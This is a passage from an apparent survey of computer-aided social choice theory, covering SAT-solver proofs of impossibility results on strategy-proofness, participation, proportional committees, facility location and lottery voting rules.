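With five alternatives, 12 × 31 = 372 variables are enough. Neutrality also means that, within a single graph, alternatives must win or lose together if renaming them leaves the graph unchanged, as when A, B and C form a cycle.

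The encoding must also express strategy-proofness without mentioning profiles. Brandt and Geist show that a voter can turn one majority graph into another at some profile exactly when their true ranking agrees with every arrow that the change reverses. Such a profile contains, for each arrow that stays the same, two voters who agree with that arrow and cancel out on every other pair. The last voter decides the remaining pairs and can reverse them by turning their ballot upside down.

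Pareto efficiency can also be checked on the majority graph. An alternative *covers* another if it beats it and everything that it beats. If A covers B, then in some profile with the same majority graph, every voter prefers A to B, so a Pareto efficient majority-based rule can never elect B. The *uncovered set* contains the alternatives that no other alternative covers, and the rule that elects all of them is Pareto efficient. A majority-based rule is therefore Pareto efficient exactly when all its winners belong to the uncovered set.

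The solver showed in seconds that, for five alternatives, no Pareto efficient majority-based rule is Fishburn-strategy-proof. The result extends to any larger number of alternatives, because adding an alternative that loses to all others does not change which of the others cover each other. With four or fewer alternatives, the uncovered set satisfies both axioms.

### A proof with 16 clauses

The formula has more than three million clauses. Brandt and Geist first extracted a minimal unsatisfiable set of 55 clauses, then found a set of 16 by repeatedly running the search on a random sample of 50 graphs.

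The resulting proof starts with a graph in which E beats B, C and D, each of these three beats A, and A beats E. Among the three, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. By symmetry, B, C and D must win or lose together, which leaves seven possible sets of winners. A successful lie rules out each of six:

| Winners | Voter's true ranking | Winners after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| {E} or {A, E} | BCDAE | {A} |
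| {B, C, D} or {B, C, D, E} | AEBCD | {E} |
| {A} | ECADB | {E} |
| {A, B, C, D} | ECADB | {A, C, D, E} |

In the first two rows, the lie makes A or E a Condorcet winner, which covers every other alternative. In the last two, the lie produces the original graph with the alternatives renamed, so neutrality determines the new winners.

All five alternatives must therefore win. But a voter with the ranking BECDA can reverse the arrows from D to A and from E to C by lying. Then C covers A and E covers D, and similar arguments show that B, C and E all win. The lie removes the voter's two worst alternatives from the winning set, which is an improvement under Fishburn but not under Kelly.

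Brandt and Geist constructed a profile for each step and never needed more than seven voters, so the theorem holds for every odd number of voters from seven up. They leave open whether it holds for fewer.

The theorem does not extend to the Kelly comparison, because the uncovered set is Kelly-strategy-proof for any number of alternatives. However, it needs only part of the Fishburn comparison. It holds even if voters compare disjoint sets as under Kelly and, among overlapping sets, compare only those where one contains the other. The threshold drops to four alternatives under a more demanding comparison, in which a voter prefers a set if it is better both when they expect the best alternative in each set to win and when they expect the worst to win.

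The result holds without neutrality, although the search is then much slower. Pareto efficiency is essential because the *top cycle*, the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it, is Fishburn-strategy-proof but can contain an alternative that all voters rank below the same other alternative.

### Voters who may be indifferent

With strict rankings, the theorem also depends on the restriction to majority-based rules. For example, the rule that returns every alternative ranked first by at least one voter is Pareto efficient and Fishburn-strategy-proof. In *Voting with Ties*, Brandt and colleagues replace this restriction with anonymity but let voters be indifferent between alternatives. Pareto efficiency now excludes an alternative if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. With at least three voters and three alternatives, no anonymous and Pareto efficient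 set rule is Fishburn-strategy-proof.

In the base case, with three voters and three alternatives, there are 13 possible rankings when ties are allowed. These give 455 profiles under anonymity and about 3.3 × 10^384 set rules. The proof extracted from the solver's output uses 21 profiles and applies strategy-proofness 89 times. A separate computation showed that any such proof needs at least 19 profiles.

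Indifference also makes it easy to extend the result to more voters. A rule for many voters gives a rule for fewer if we add voters who are indifferent between all alternatives, and these added voters don't affect Pareto efficiency.

If the rule must also be neutral, two voters and three profiles are enough. We write A(BC) for a voter who ranks A first and is indifferent between B and C.

1. With the ballots ABC and BAC, Pareto efficiency excludes C. By anonymity and neutrality, A and B both win.
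2. With ABC and (BC)A, Pareto efficiency again excludes C. If only A won, voter 2 could report BAC and get {A, B}. If only B won, voter 2 in the first profile could report (BC)A and get {B} instead of {A, B}. So A and B both win.
3. With A(BC) and (BC)A, neutrality requires B and C to win or lose together. If they win, voter 1 can report ABC and get {A, B}. If they lose, A wins alone, and voter 1 in the second profile can report A(BC) to get {A} instead of {A, B}. Either way, a lie succeeds.

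The rule that returns all Pareto efficient alternatives fails at the third profile. It returns {A, B, C}, and voter 1 can get {A, B} by reporting ABC. Under Kelly these two sets are incomparable, and the rule is Kelly-strategy-proof, so this theorem needs Fishburn too. It also needs the strong form of Pareto efficiency. If an alternative is excluded only when everyone strictly prefers another, the rule that returns all first-ranked alternatives works again.

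### An impossibility under Kelly

Brandt and colleagues also prove an impossibility for the Kelly comparison, but only for set rules determined by the *majority margins*, such as Borda's and Kemeny's. The margin of A over B is the number of voters who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. With at least three voters and three alternatives, no Pareto efficient rule determined by these margins is Kelly-strategy-proof.

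The proof begins with Condorcet's profile, where some alternative must win. By the symmetry of the profile, we can suppose that it is B.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Why B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | CAB | BCA | Supposed |
| ABC | CAB | B(AC) | Otherwise voter 3 would report BCA |
| ABC | (AC)B | BCA | Same margins as the row above |
| ABC | ACB | BCA | Otherwise voter 2 in the row above would report ACB |
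| ABC | (ABC) | (ABC) | Same margins as the row above |

In the last profile, voter 1 prefers A to B and nobody else minds, so Pareto efficiency excludes B.

Both the theorem and this proof depend on allowing voters to be indifferent, because with strict rankings the uncovered set depends only on the margins and satisfies both axioms. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* notes that the same assumption is behind Brandt's earlier theorem that a set rule cannot be Kelly-strategy-proof if it elects the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one. For strict rankings, *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) proves an impossibility theorem that combines Pareto efficiency with a Condorcet axiom, but it assumes even-chance lotteries.

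The conflict disappears if each voter only divides the alternatives into approved and disapproved ones and is indifferent within each group. *Approval voting*, which elects the alternatives with the most approvals, then satisfies the axioms of both theorems by Brandt and colleagues.

### Proportional committees

Approval voting can also elect a committee of k members by giving the seats to the k candidates with the most approvals. It remains strategy-proof if an alphabetical rule breaks ties, but it can ignore large minorities. If five voters approve A, B and C and four approve only D, a committee of three consists of A, B and C.

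*Proportional approval voting* represents minorities better. A voter contributes 1 point to a committee for the first member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the committee with the most points wins. However, voters can manipulate it by hiding their support for popular candidates. Suppose there are three seats, three voters approve A, B and C, and two approve A, B and D. The rule elects A, B and C. If one of the last two voters claims to approve only D, the rule elects A, B and D, all of whom that voter likes.

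Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, shows that no rule can avoid this conflict, even with very weak axioms:

- *Proportionality* applies only when any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common. If at least n/k of the n voters then approve only candidate c, c must get a seat.
- *Strategy-proofness* only rules out lies in which a voter leaves out candidates they approve. Such a lie succeeds if the voter keeps every approved committee member and gains another.
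- *Weak efficiency* forbids electing a candidate whom nobody approves, as long as enough other candidates have some support.

No rule that always returns a single committee satisfies all three axioms when there are k ≥ 3 seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters divisible by k. The smallest case has k = 3 seats, m = 4 candidates and n = 3 voters. Each voter has 14 possible ballots (everything except approving nobody or everybody), which gives 14³ = 2,744 profiles, each with at most four possible committees.

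### One step repeated seven times

With three seats and four candidates, exactly one candidate loses. In every profile in the table, one voter approves two candidates and the other two voters approve one each. Proportionality requires that the candidates approved by those other two voters win, so the loser is one of the first voter's two candidates.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
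| AB | C | D | B (supposed) |
| B | AC | D | A |
| B | A | CD | C |
| B | AD | C | D |
| B | D | AC | A |
| B | CD | A | C |
| B | C | AD | D |
| AB | C | D | A |

In the second row, voter 2 approves A as well as C. D must still win. If D lost, voters 1 and 2 could exclude D by reporting AB and AC when they truly approved all of A, B and C, and at least one of these two lies would succeed. A and C must also win, because voter 2 could get both by reporting only C, so B still loses.

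Voter 1 now drops A and approves only B. Proportionality requires B and D to win. If C lost, A would win too, and a voter who truly approves both A and B would have gained B by dropping A. So C wins and A loses. Each later row follows from the one before in the same way, and the last row contradicts the first.

The theorem first appeared in 2018 without weak efficiency. Peters added this axiom after three readers found a gap in the step that extends the result to more candidates. The gap was in the part of the proof done by hand, not in the solver's result.

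### Changing the axioms for committees

The impossibility survives some changes to the proportionality axiom. One can, for example, replace it with the requirement that every party get a seat when the ballots divide the candidates into at most k parties. It is more sensitive to the numbers of seats and voters:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| n is not a multiple of k | The solver finds suitable rules for small numbers |
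| More than n/(k + 1) voters are enough for a seat, on all profiles | Impossible for k ≥ 3 and n ≥ k² |
| One seat | Approval voting works |
| Two seats | The solver finds suitable rules for small numbers |
| Two seats, odd n | Approval voting works, even against all lies |

With two seats and an even number of voters, the impossibility holds again for four or more candidates if both main axioms are strengthened. Strategy-proofness must cover all lies, and a group of n/k voters with identical ballots must get a representative even if they approve several candidates.

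Allowing ties between committees does not remove the conflict either. In *Analysing Irresolute Multiwinner Voting Rules with Approval Ballots via SAT Solving*, Kluiving, de Vries and colleagues assume that voters judge a committee by how many of its members they approve and compare sets of committees using Kelly's preference extension. They prove that no rule is proportional, strategy-proof and Pareto efficient for the same numbers of seats, candidates and voters as in Peters's theorem. Pareto efficiency is stronger than the weak efficiency that Peters uses, and Kluiving and colleagues show that their theorem fails without it.

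### Parties that can win several seats

*Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022) shows that proportionality and strategy-proofness still conflict when voters approve parties, each of which can win more than one seat. The two are compatible in two closely related settings: when every voter approves just one party, and when the outcome can divide power between the parties in any proportions rather than in whole seats.

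The axioms are anonymity, *weak representation* and strategy-proofness. With n voters and k seats, weak representation requires that a party get a seat if at least n/k voters approve only that party. Strategy-proofness requires that no voter can increase the total number of seats for the parties they approve by lying. No rule satisfies all three axioms when k is at least 3, there are more parties than seats, and n is divisible by 2k.

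The smallest case is k = 3, m = 4 and n = 6. Three voters would not be enough, because each could fill one seat with a party they approve, regardless of the other ballots. With six voters there are 15^6 profiles, more than 11 million, and 20 ways to distribute the seats. This gives about 10^14,819,545 rules. Delemazure and colleagues made the search manageable in three ways:

1. Anonymity leaves 38,760 profiles.
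2. They kept only profiles in which no voter approves all four parties, no party has more than four approvals, and the ballots contain at most 11 approvals in total. If no rule works on these profiles, none works on all of them.
3. They omitted the variables for committees that violate weak representation.

The formula still had 21,418,593 constraints, but a solver needed less than a minute to prove it unsatisfiable.

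The proof is much harder to read. The smallest unsatisfiable set that Delemazure and colleagues found has more than 20,000 constraints and involves 635 profiles. They describe it as the largest computer proof in social choice theory. The previous record, by Brandl and colleagues, used 386 profiles. Adding Pareto efficiency to the axioms reduces the set to roughly 500 constraints, but the written proof still takes 11 pages.

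The impossibility requires more parties than seats. Otherwise, a rule can satisfy weak representation by ignoring the ballots and giving every party at least one seat. To exclude such rules, Delemazure and colleagues strengthen the axiom so that a party gets at least two seats if 2n/k voters approve only that party, at least three if 3n/k voters do, and so on. The impossibility then holds whenever there are at least three seats and at least four parties.

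The impossibility also depends on counting seats to decide whether a lie succeeds. If a lie succeeds only when it preserves everything the voter already had and adds to it, as in Peters's axiom, the solver finds a rule for the smallest case. Another option is to require strategy-proofness only for voters who approve none of the elected parties. *Chamberlin–Courant approval voting*, which gives as many voters as possible at least one representative, satisfies both this weaker axiom and weak representation, but proportional approval voting does not satisfy both. Delemazure and colleagues could not show that anonymity is necessary for the impossibility, and they suspect that it holds without anonymity.

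## Searches that returned a working rule

When a search succeeds, the solver returns a rule as a table of winners, which anyone can check against the axioms without relying on the solver. However, the table comes without a formula or explanation, and there may be no suitable rule for one more voter. This happens when the search is for a rule that avoids the no-show paradox, in which a voter does better by staying home than by voting.

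### The no-show paradox

Suppose that ten voters cast these ballots:

| Ballot | ABDC | BDCA | CABD | DCAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The *maximin rule* elects the alternative whose worst majority margin is highest. Here A and D each lose to some other alternative by 6 votes, while B and C tie with a worst defeat of 4 votes. Alphabetical tie-breaking elects B. If a voter with the ranking ABCD joins, B's worst defeat grows to 5 votes and C's shrinks to 3, so C wins. The new voter prefers B to C and so gets a worse result by voting. Breaking the original tie in favour of C creates the same problem for a voter with the ranking DCBA, who could change the winner from C to B by joining.

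*Participation* requires that no voter can get a preferred outcome by abstaining. A choice rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no choice rule satisfies both axioms when there are at least four alternatives and at least 25 voters. A later proof needed only 21 voters, and *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, by Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters, showed that the exact threshold for four alternatives is 12. With three alternatives, maximin with alphabetical tie-breaking satisfies both axioms for any number of voters.

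### Encoding several electorates at once

The participation axiom relates profiles with different numbers of voters, so the table has to cover every electorate size from one voter up to some maximum. With four alternatives and 15 voters, there are more than 10^20 profiles. Brandt, Geist and Peters therefore began with rules that depend only on the majority margins. Four alternatives have six margins, and each additional voter multiplies the number of possible margin combinations by about 1.5, rather than the 24 for profiles.

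Their program starts with all margins at zero, adds each of the 24 rankings in turn, and repeats this for every combination it reaches. For each combination T and alternative a, the variable x[T,a] equals 1 if a wins. Condorcet consistency fixes these variables wherever there is a Condorcet winner. For participation, let T' be the result of adding a voter with the ranking ABCD to T. If B wins at T, then A or B must win at T':

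x[T,B] ≤ x[T',A] + x[T',B].

For up to 15 voters, the formula has 50 million variables and 2 billion clauses. The program took 6.5 hours to write it, and the solver took 50 minutes to solve it.

A rule found in this way shows that the axioms are compatible, but an unsatisfiable formula excludes only rules based on the margins. To exclude all other rules, Brandt, Geist and Peters examined the contradiction for 12 voters. It used only ten of the 24 rankings, and every profile in it contained the ballots ABDC, BDCA, CABD and DCAB. They then searched over actual profiles that contained these four ballots and used only those ten rankings. The resulting formula was small enough to solve and was also unsatisfiable.

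### The proof for 12 voters

The resulting proof starts from the ten ballots in the example above. Call this profile P, and suppose that A or B wins. If two voters with the ranking ABCD join, participation requires that A or B still win. Call the new 12-voter profile Q.

Participation also restricts what happens when voters leave, since they must not get anything better than before. If the winner is last on their ballot, it therefore has to stay the same. The table follows the possible winners at Q, where R is the profile reached in the second row:

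| Winner | Change | Winner by participation | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at Q | Two BDCA voters leave, one ACDB voter joins | A | C |
| B at Q | One DCAB voter and two CABD voters leave | B or D | none |
| B at R | Two BADC voters join | B | A |
| D at R | One ABCD voter leaves, three DCBA voters join | D | B |

Every case ends with a Condorcet winner that does not win. If C or D wins at P, we can swap A with D and B with C throughout the argument. The swap leaves P unchanged because it only exchanges ballots that equally many voters cast.

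The same proof works with more than four alternatives if every voter ranks the additional ones last. The additional ones can then never win, because a single voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner, and a voter who joins must not change the winner from one of the top four to one they rank below all four. More alternatives might lower the threshold further, but Brandt, Geist and Peters could not check this because five alternatives already have 120 possible rankings.

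### The rule for up to 11 voters

The rule is a 28-megabyte text file. Each of its 1,204,215 rows lists a combination of six margins, a number of voters that can produce it, and a winner. About 80% of the combinations have a Condorcet winner, so Condorcet consistency determines the winner in those rows. The search also required the rule to be Pareto efficient and to choose a winner from the top cycle. Neither requirement lowered the maximum of 11 voters.

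The rule picks a maximin winner in 99.8% of the rows and a Kemeny winner in 98%. It picks the same winner as maximin with alphabetical tie-breaking in 95%. The 0.2% of rows where it doesn't pick a maximin winner are essential, because Brandt, Geist and Peters show that a rule that always picks one can satisfy participation for at most six voters. For rules that always pick a Kemeny winner, the maximum is three.

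Unlike maximin, the new rule never elects a *Condorcet loser*, an alternative that loses to every other by majority. When the number of voters is unlimited, avoiding Condorcet losers is hard to combine even with *positive involvement*, a weaker form of participation which requires only that a winner not lose because a voter who ranks it first joins. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, considers set rules that elect a Condorcet winner alone, never elect a Condorcet loser, and satisfy positive involvement. He proves that, with five alternatives, such a rule must sometimes produce a tie that includes an alternative no single additional voter could make the sole winner. Maximin avoids such ties but sometimes elects Condorcet losers. Whether the impossibility already holds with four alternatives is open. The proof uses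 profiles with up to 261 voters, far more than a search for a complete table could cover.

### Participation for set rules

For set rules, the threshold depends on how voters compare sets of winners. An optimist looks only at the best alternative in each set, and a pessimist only at the worst. Brandt, Geist and Peters found exact thresholds for four alternatives:

| Who must not gain by abstaining | A rule exists for up to | No rule exists from |
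|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 16 voters | 17 voters |
| Pessimists | 13 voters | 14 voters |
| Both | 11 voters | 12 voters |

The thresholds differ because the two axioms allow different steps in a proof. If an optimist whose favourite is among the winners joins, that candidate must remain a winner. If a pessimist whose last choice is among the winners leaves, that candidate must also remain a winner. The proof for 12 voters needs both kinds of step.

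The proof for optimists can only add voters. It again starts with P and adds two ABCD voters, so that A or B is among the winners. If A is a winner, adding three ACBD voters makes C the Condorcet winner, although A should still win. If B is a winner, adding five BACD voters makes A the Condorcet winner, although B should still win. The second case uses 10 + 2 + 5 = 17 voters.

The earlier theorem for pessimists required 971 voters, five alternatives and an additional axiom. For lottery rules, the threshold is 12 voters if abstaining must not benefit anyone under any utility function that fits their ranking.

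### A finer strategy-proof set rule

A solver can also refute a conjecture that a known rule is the best possible. Under the Kelly comparison, the set rule that always returns all alternatives is strategy-proof but useless for making a decision. Researchers therefore look for strategy-proof rules with small sets of winners. One set rule is *finer* than another if its winners are always among the other's winners, and are sometimes fewer.

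Earlier results suggested that the *bipartisan set* might be the finest Kelly-strategy-proof rule based on majority graphs. The rule comes from a game in which two players each choose an alternative, and the player whose choice beats the other's by majority wins. With an odd number of voters, this game has a unique equilibrium, in which the players generally choose at random. The bipartisan set contains every alternative they choose with positive probability.

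Brandt and Geist asked a SAT solver for a Kelly-strategy-proof rule finer than the bipartisan set for five alternatives and got one within seconds. The two rules differ on only one majority graph, apart from renamings of the alternatives. This is the graph at the start of the 16-clause proof, in which B, C and D form a cycle, E beats all three, and A loses to all three but beats E. The bipartisan set contains all five alternatives on this graph, while the new rule leaves out E. A further search showed that this is the only Kelly-strategy-proof rule for five alternatives finer than the bipartisan set.

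With six alternatives there are more such rules, so Brandt and Geist looked for one with few winners on average. Listing all the solutions would have taken too long, so they repeatedly added a constraint that the next rule be finer than the last, until no finer rule existed. They then required a smaller set of winners on at least one majority graph and started again. The rule they found elects 45% of the alternatives on average, compared with 50% for the bipartisan set. They used these rules to study the axiom and did not propose them for actual elections.

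### Placing a facility when voters can use several names

In online votes, one person may be able to cast several ballots under different names. A rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, casting extra ballots, or both. This axiom also relates a rule's outcomes for electorates of different sizes.

Nodoka Okada, Taiki Todo and Makoto Yokoo used a SAT solver to study this problem for a facility that must be placed at a point on a network, such as a grid. Each voter also lives at a point. Voters want a public good, such as a station, to be close and a public bad, such as a waste dump, to be far away. Distance is the number of steps along the network, and voters are indifferent between points at the same distance.

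*SAT-Based Automated Mechanism Design for False-Name-Proof Facility Location* (Loustalot Knapp, 2021) keeps the search small by considering only rules that depend on which points are occupied, not on how many voters live at each. If any false-name-proof and Pareto efficient rule exists, then one of this kind does too. The 2×2 grid has 15 non-empty sets of occupied points, which give 36 variables when only Pareto efficient outcomes are counted. The table covers any number of voters, so here only the size of the network limits the result.

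The solver reproduced known results and found new rules for the 2×2 grid. For a public bad on the 2×3 grid, it found suitable rules but showed that none is onto, so each leaves at least one point that can never receive the facility. For a public good on a cycle of six points, no rule works unless the voters at one trusted point never cheat, in which case a working rule exists.

There is also a short proof by hand for a cycle of six, which Todo, Okada and Yokoo give along with general theorems in *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures*. Suppose the points are numbered from 1 to 6 and the facility goes to point 1 when all points are occupied.

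1. Let only points 2, 3, 4 and 5 be occupied. The facility must then go to one of these four points, by Pareto efficiency. If it goes to point 2, a voter at point 5 can add ballots at points 1 and 6, which moves it to point 1 and reduces the distance from 3 to 2. If it goes to point 4 or 5, a voter at point 2 gains in the same way. So it goes to point 3.
2. If the voters at point 2 leave, the facility stays at point 3. Otherwise, a voter at point 3 could bring it back by adding a ballot at point 2.
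3. By symmetry, it goes to point 5 when points 3, 4, 5 and 6 are occupied, and stays there when the voters at point 6 leave.

When only points 3, 4 and 5 are occupied, the facility therefore has to go to both point 3 and point 5, which is a contradiction.

The impossibility extends to any network that contains such a cycle without shortcuts that would change the distances. A 2×2×2 grid contains one, so no rule works in three or more dimensions. A similar argument excludes the 3×3 grid and therefore every larger one. For a public bad on grids with two rows, Osoegawa, Todo and Yokoo (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Locating a Public Bad on Grid Graphs*, settled the remaining cases. The table shows where false-name-proof and Pareto efficient rules exist:

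| Network | Public good | Public bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 grid | yes | yes |
| 2×m grid, m = 3, 5, 7, … | yes | yes |
| 2×m grid, m = 4, 6, 8, … | yes | no |
| Grid with both sides at least 3 | no | left open by Todo and colleagues |
| Grid with three or more dimensions | no | left open by Todo and colleagues |
| Cycle of 3 to 5 points | yes | yes |
| Cycle of 6 or more points | no | no |

### From a table to a formula

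Some tables have a short description. For a public good on cycles of up to five points, the rule can put the points in a fixed order and choose the first one that is Pareto efficient. On a cycle of five, the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 works, so five numbers replace a table with 31 rows. The order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 fails because a voter can gain by lying. With voters at points 3, 4 and 5, it puts the facility at point 3. If the voter at point 5 claims to live at point 1, the facility moves to point 1, and that voter's distance to it falls from 2 steps to 1.

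A formula can also cover networks of every size, which a finite set of tables cannot. *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (Nehama, Todo and Yokoo, 2019) gives a single rule for a family of networks that includes all 2×m grids.

If a table has no obvious pattern, researchers can ask the solver for all solutions. This works when there are few, as with the 17 strategy-proof choice rules for two voters and three alternatives. If there are too many, additional axioms may exclude the irregular ones. For the no-show paradox, however, requiring Pareto efficiency and winners from the top cycle did not produce a recognisable rule, and Brandt, Geist and Peters knew of no description shorter than the table.

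A pattern in small cases can also be misleading. For a public bad, the 2×2 and 2×3 grids both have suitable rules, but the 2×4 grid does not. Brandt and Geist encountered similar problems when they looked for axioms that would single out the bipartisan set:

- *Composition-consistency* requires, roughly, that a rule treat a group of similar alternatives first as one alternative and then as a separate election. With up to five alternatives, no rule that satisfies this axiom and Kelly-strategy-proofness is finer than the bipartisan set. With six, the solver found one.
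- *Set-monotonicity* requires that the winners stay the same when losing alternatives fall on some ballots. With up to six alternatives, no Pareto efficient rule with this property has fewer winners on average than the bipartisan set, which elects exactly half of the alternatives. With seven, the solver found one that elects 49.73%.

Whether another pattern found by Brandt and Geist holds in general is still unresolved. With four alternatives, the uncovered set is a majority-based rule that is Fishburn-strategy-proof, elects any Condorcet winner alone, and is finer than the top cycle, but no such rule exists for five, six or seven. The search took about three minutes for six alternatives and almost 24 hours for seven, so searching eight was infeasible, and they did not find an inductive proof.

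Listing all solutions can fail even when the question is about rules with known formulas. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* tests the conjecture that the Simple Stable Voting winner is always among the Split Cycle winners when no two majority margins are equal. The conjecture holds for up to six alternatives, but a SAT solver took 73 seconds to find a counterexample with seven. To see what the counterexamples have in common, the researchers had the solver list them one by one. After 19 days it had found more than 9.8 million and was still finding new ones at a steady rate.

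## Rules that use chance: linear programs and SMT

The linear relaxation describes lottery rules, so linear programming can find the best one if the axioms are linear. Some natural axioms for lotteries are nonlinear, and a search that includes them requires an SMT solver.

### Gibbard's theorem on lotteries

A lottery rule is usually called strategy-proof if no voter can raise their expected utility by lying, whatever utility function fits their ranking. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, for strict rankings, every strategy-proof lottery rule is a probability mixture of strategy-proof rules that are each *unilateral* or *duple*. He calls a rule unilateral if it depends on only one voter's ballot, and duple if it only ever elects one of two fixed alternatives.

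*Random dictatorship* elects the favourite of a randomly drawn voter, so it is a mixture of unilateral rules. *Random duple* draws two alternatives at random and elects the one that a majority prefers. It is strategy-proof because a voter who misreports the order of the two can only help the one they like less. With the ballots ABC, ABC and CBA, random dictatorship elects A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Random duple also elects A with probability 2/3, but it elects the compromise B with probability 1/3.

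However, random duple still elects B with probability 1/3 if all three voters report ABC, although everyone prefers A. Every duple rule for three or more alternatives has this problem. This leads to a corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein: with at least three alternatives, a strategy-proof lottery rule that never elects a Pareto-dominated alternative is a mixture of dictatorships. The proof has two steps:

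1. The mixture cannot contain a duple rule. If such a rule elects only A or B, it still elects one of them when everyone prefers C to both.
2. Each unilateral rule in the mixture is a dictatorship. Suppose it depends only on voter 1, who prefers A to B. If everyone else also preferred A to B, B would have probability 0. The rule ignores everyone else, so B has probability 0 whatever they report.

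The theorem also gives a new proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A choice rule involves no chance, so every rule in its mixture must be the choice rule itself. The choice rule is therefore unilateral or duple. In Endriss's list of 17 strategy-proof choice rules, the two dictatorships are unilateral and the other 15 are duple.

Mixtures of dictatorships can still be inefficient when we take the voters' utilities into account. Suppose two voters with the rankings ABC and CBA both value their favourite at 1, B at 0.6 and their last choice at 0. Random dictatorship gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both would rather have B for certain. Gibbard shows that the only strategy-proof rules that avoid this for all possible utilities are the dictatorships themselves.

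The main theorem fails if voters may be indifferent between alternatives. In a *serial dictatorship*, voter 1 keeps only their favourite alternatives, voter 2 keeps only their favourites among those, and so on. A fixed order breaks any remaining ties. This rule is strategy-proof but is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

### Designing a rule for known utilities

Gibbard considered all such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways to make a collective decision. Automated mechanism design avoids his theorem by restricting the preferences that voters can have. The designer lists each voter's possible *types*, meaning their possible utilities, and the probability of each type. The rule has to be strategy-proof only for these types.

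An example by Conitzer and Sandholm shows how chance can help. Voter 1 has two equally likely types, and voter 2 has only one. Their utilities are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, first type | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Voter 1, second type | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A rule that maximises total utility elects C for the first type and A for the second. But a voter of the first type would then claim to be of the second, because they prefer A to C. Without chance, the best strategy-proof rule elects B for the first type and A for the second, with an expected total of (2 + 8)/2 = 5. With chance, the rule can toss a coin between B and C for the first type. This gives that voter an expected utility of 1, the same as they would get by lying, and raises the expected total to (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5.

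Chance also makes the best rule easier to compute, because the problem is NP-complete only without it, as mentioned earlier. The proof starts from another problem known to be NP-complete: given a network of points, is there a set of K points of which no two are neighbours? Conitzer and Sandholm give each voter one type per point and choose the utilities so that the rule faces these options:

- If both voters name the same point, the rule can elect a good outcome, worth 2 to each, or a poor one, worth 1 to each.
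- If they name two neighbours, it has to favour one voter, who gets a very high utility, while the other gets 1.
- If they name two points that are not neighbours, each gets 2.

Suppose the rule elects the good outcome for two neighbouring points. When one voter's type is the first point and the other's is the second, one of them gets a utility of only 1. That voter can get the good outcome, worth 2, by naming the other's point. A strategy-proof rule that meets the target for total utility therefore needs K points with the good outcome, no two of which are neighbours.

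The rule can avoid this difficulty by tossing a coin to choose which voter to favour when the two name neighbours. Both voters then have a high expected utility and no reason to lie, so the rule can elect the good outcome for every point.

The rule's table still grows exponentially with the number of voters, so the method suits small groups. In *Open problem*, a note first prepared for a 2015 research programme, Conitzer (2026) adds that the problem without chance is NP-hard even if only one person reports a type. It becomes easy if the rule can charge people and money leaving the group doesn't count as a loss. He lists the complexity as open when payments must add up to zero.

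### Accepting some manipulability

Mennle and Seuken allow all utility functions but tolerate small gains from lying. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and define a rule's *manipulability* as the most expected utility that any voter can gain by lying. A manipulability of 0 means the rule is strategy-proof. At a manipulability of 1, some lie can replace a voter's last choice with their first.

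A small change to the upper-set constraint expresses this measure. For every lie and every set U of a voter's k best alternatives, the constraint becomes

x[P',U] ≤ x[P,U] + ε,

where P is the true profile, P' is the profile after the lie and ε is the permitted manipulability.

The other measure is the *deficit*, which describes how far a rule falls short of some goal. The designer assigns each alternative a at each profile P a value v(P,a) between 0 and 1, such as the share of voters who rank it first. The deficit at P is the highest value of any alternative minus the expected value of the lottery, and the rule's deficit is the largest deficit at any profile. To find the best rule for a given ε, the linear program minimises a variable D subject to the constraints above and, for every P,

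D ≥ max v(P,a) − (the sum of v(P,a) x[P,a] over all a).

Solving this for every ε gives a curve, the *frontier*, which shows the lowest possible deficit at each level of manipulability. Mennle and Seuken consider a rule that chooses at random between two other rules. Its manipulability is at most the average of the two rules' manipulabilities, weighted by the probabilities, and its deficit is at most the same weighted average of their deficits. The frontier is therefore convex, so each increase in manipulability reduces the deficit by no more than the previous increase of the same size.

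The frontier also consists of finitely many straight segments. Between two neighbouring corners, the best rules are exactly the mixtures of the best rules at those corners, so only the corners need to be found. Mennle and Seuken find them by extending known segments until they cross and solving the linear program at the crossing point. If K is the number of corners and ε₁ is the smallest positive manipulability at a corner, they solve the linear program at most 4K + log₂(1/ε₁) − 1 times.

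A mixture can even be better than both of its parts. In an example with one voter, the goal is to elect that voter's favourite. Two rules consider only how the voter orders B and C, and elect A, B and C with these probabilities:

| Ballot | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| B above C | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 5/9, 1/9, 1/3 |
| C above B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/9, 5/9, 1/3 |

The first rule has manipulability 1/3 and deficit 1, and the second has manipulability 4/9 and deficit 8/9. If we use the first with probability 4/7 and the second with probability 3/7, both ballots give the same probabilities, 5/21, 9/21 and 7/21. The mixture is therefore strategy-proof, and its deficit is only 16/21.

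### The frontiers for plurality and veto scoring

Mennle and Seuken computed the frontier for three voters, three alternatives and two goals. Under plurality scoring, an alternative's value is the share of voters who rank it first. Under veto scoring, it is the share who do not rank it last.

| Goal | Manipulability at the corners | Best strategy-proof rule | Its deficit | Rule with deficit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
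| Plurality | 0, 1/3 | Random dictatorship | 1/9 | Uniform plurality |
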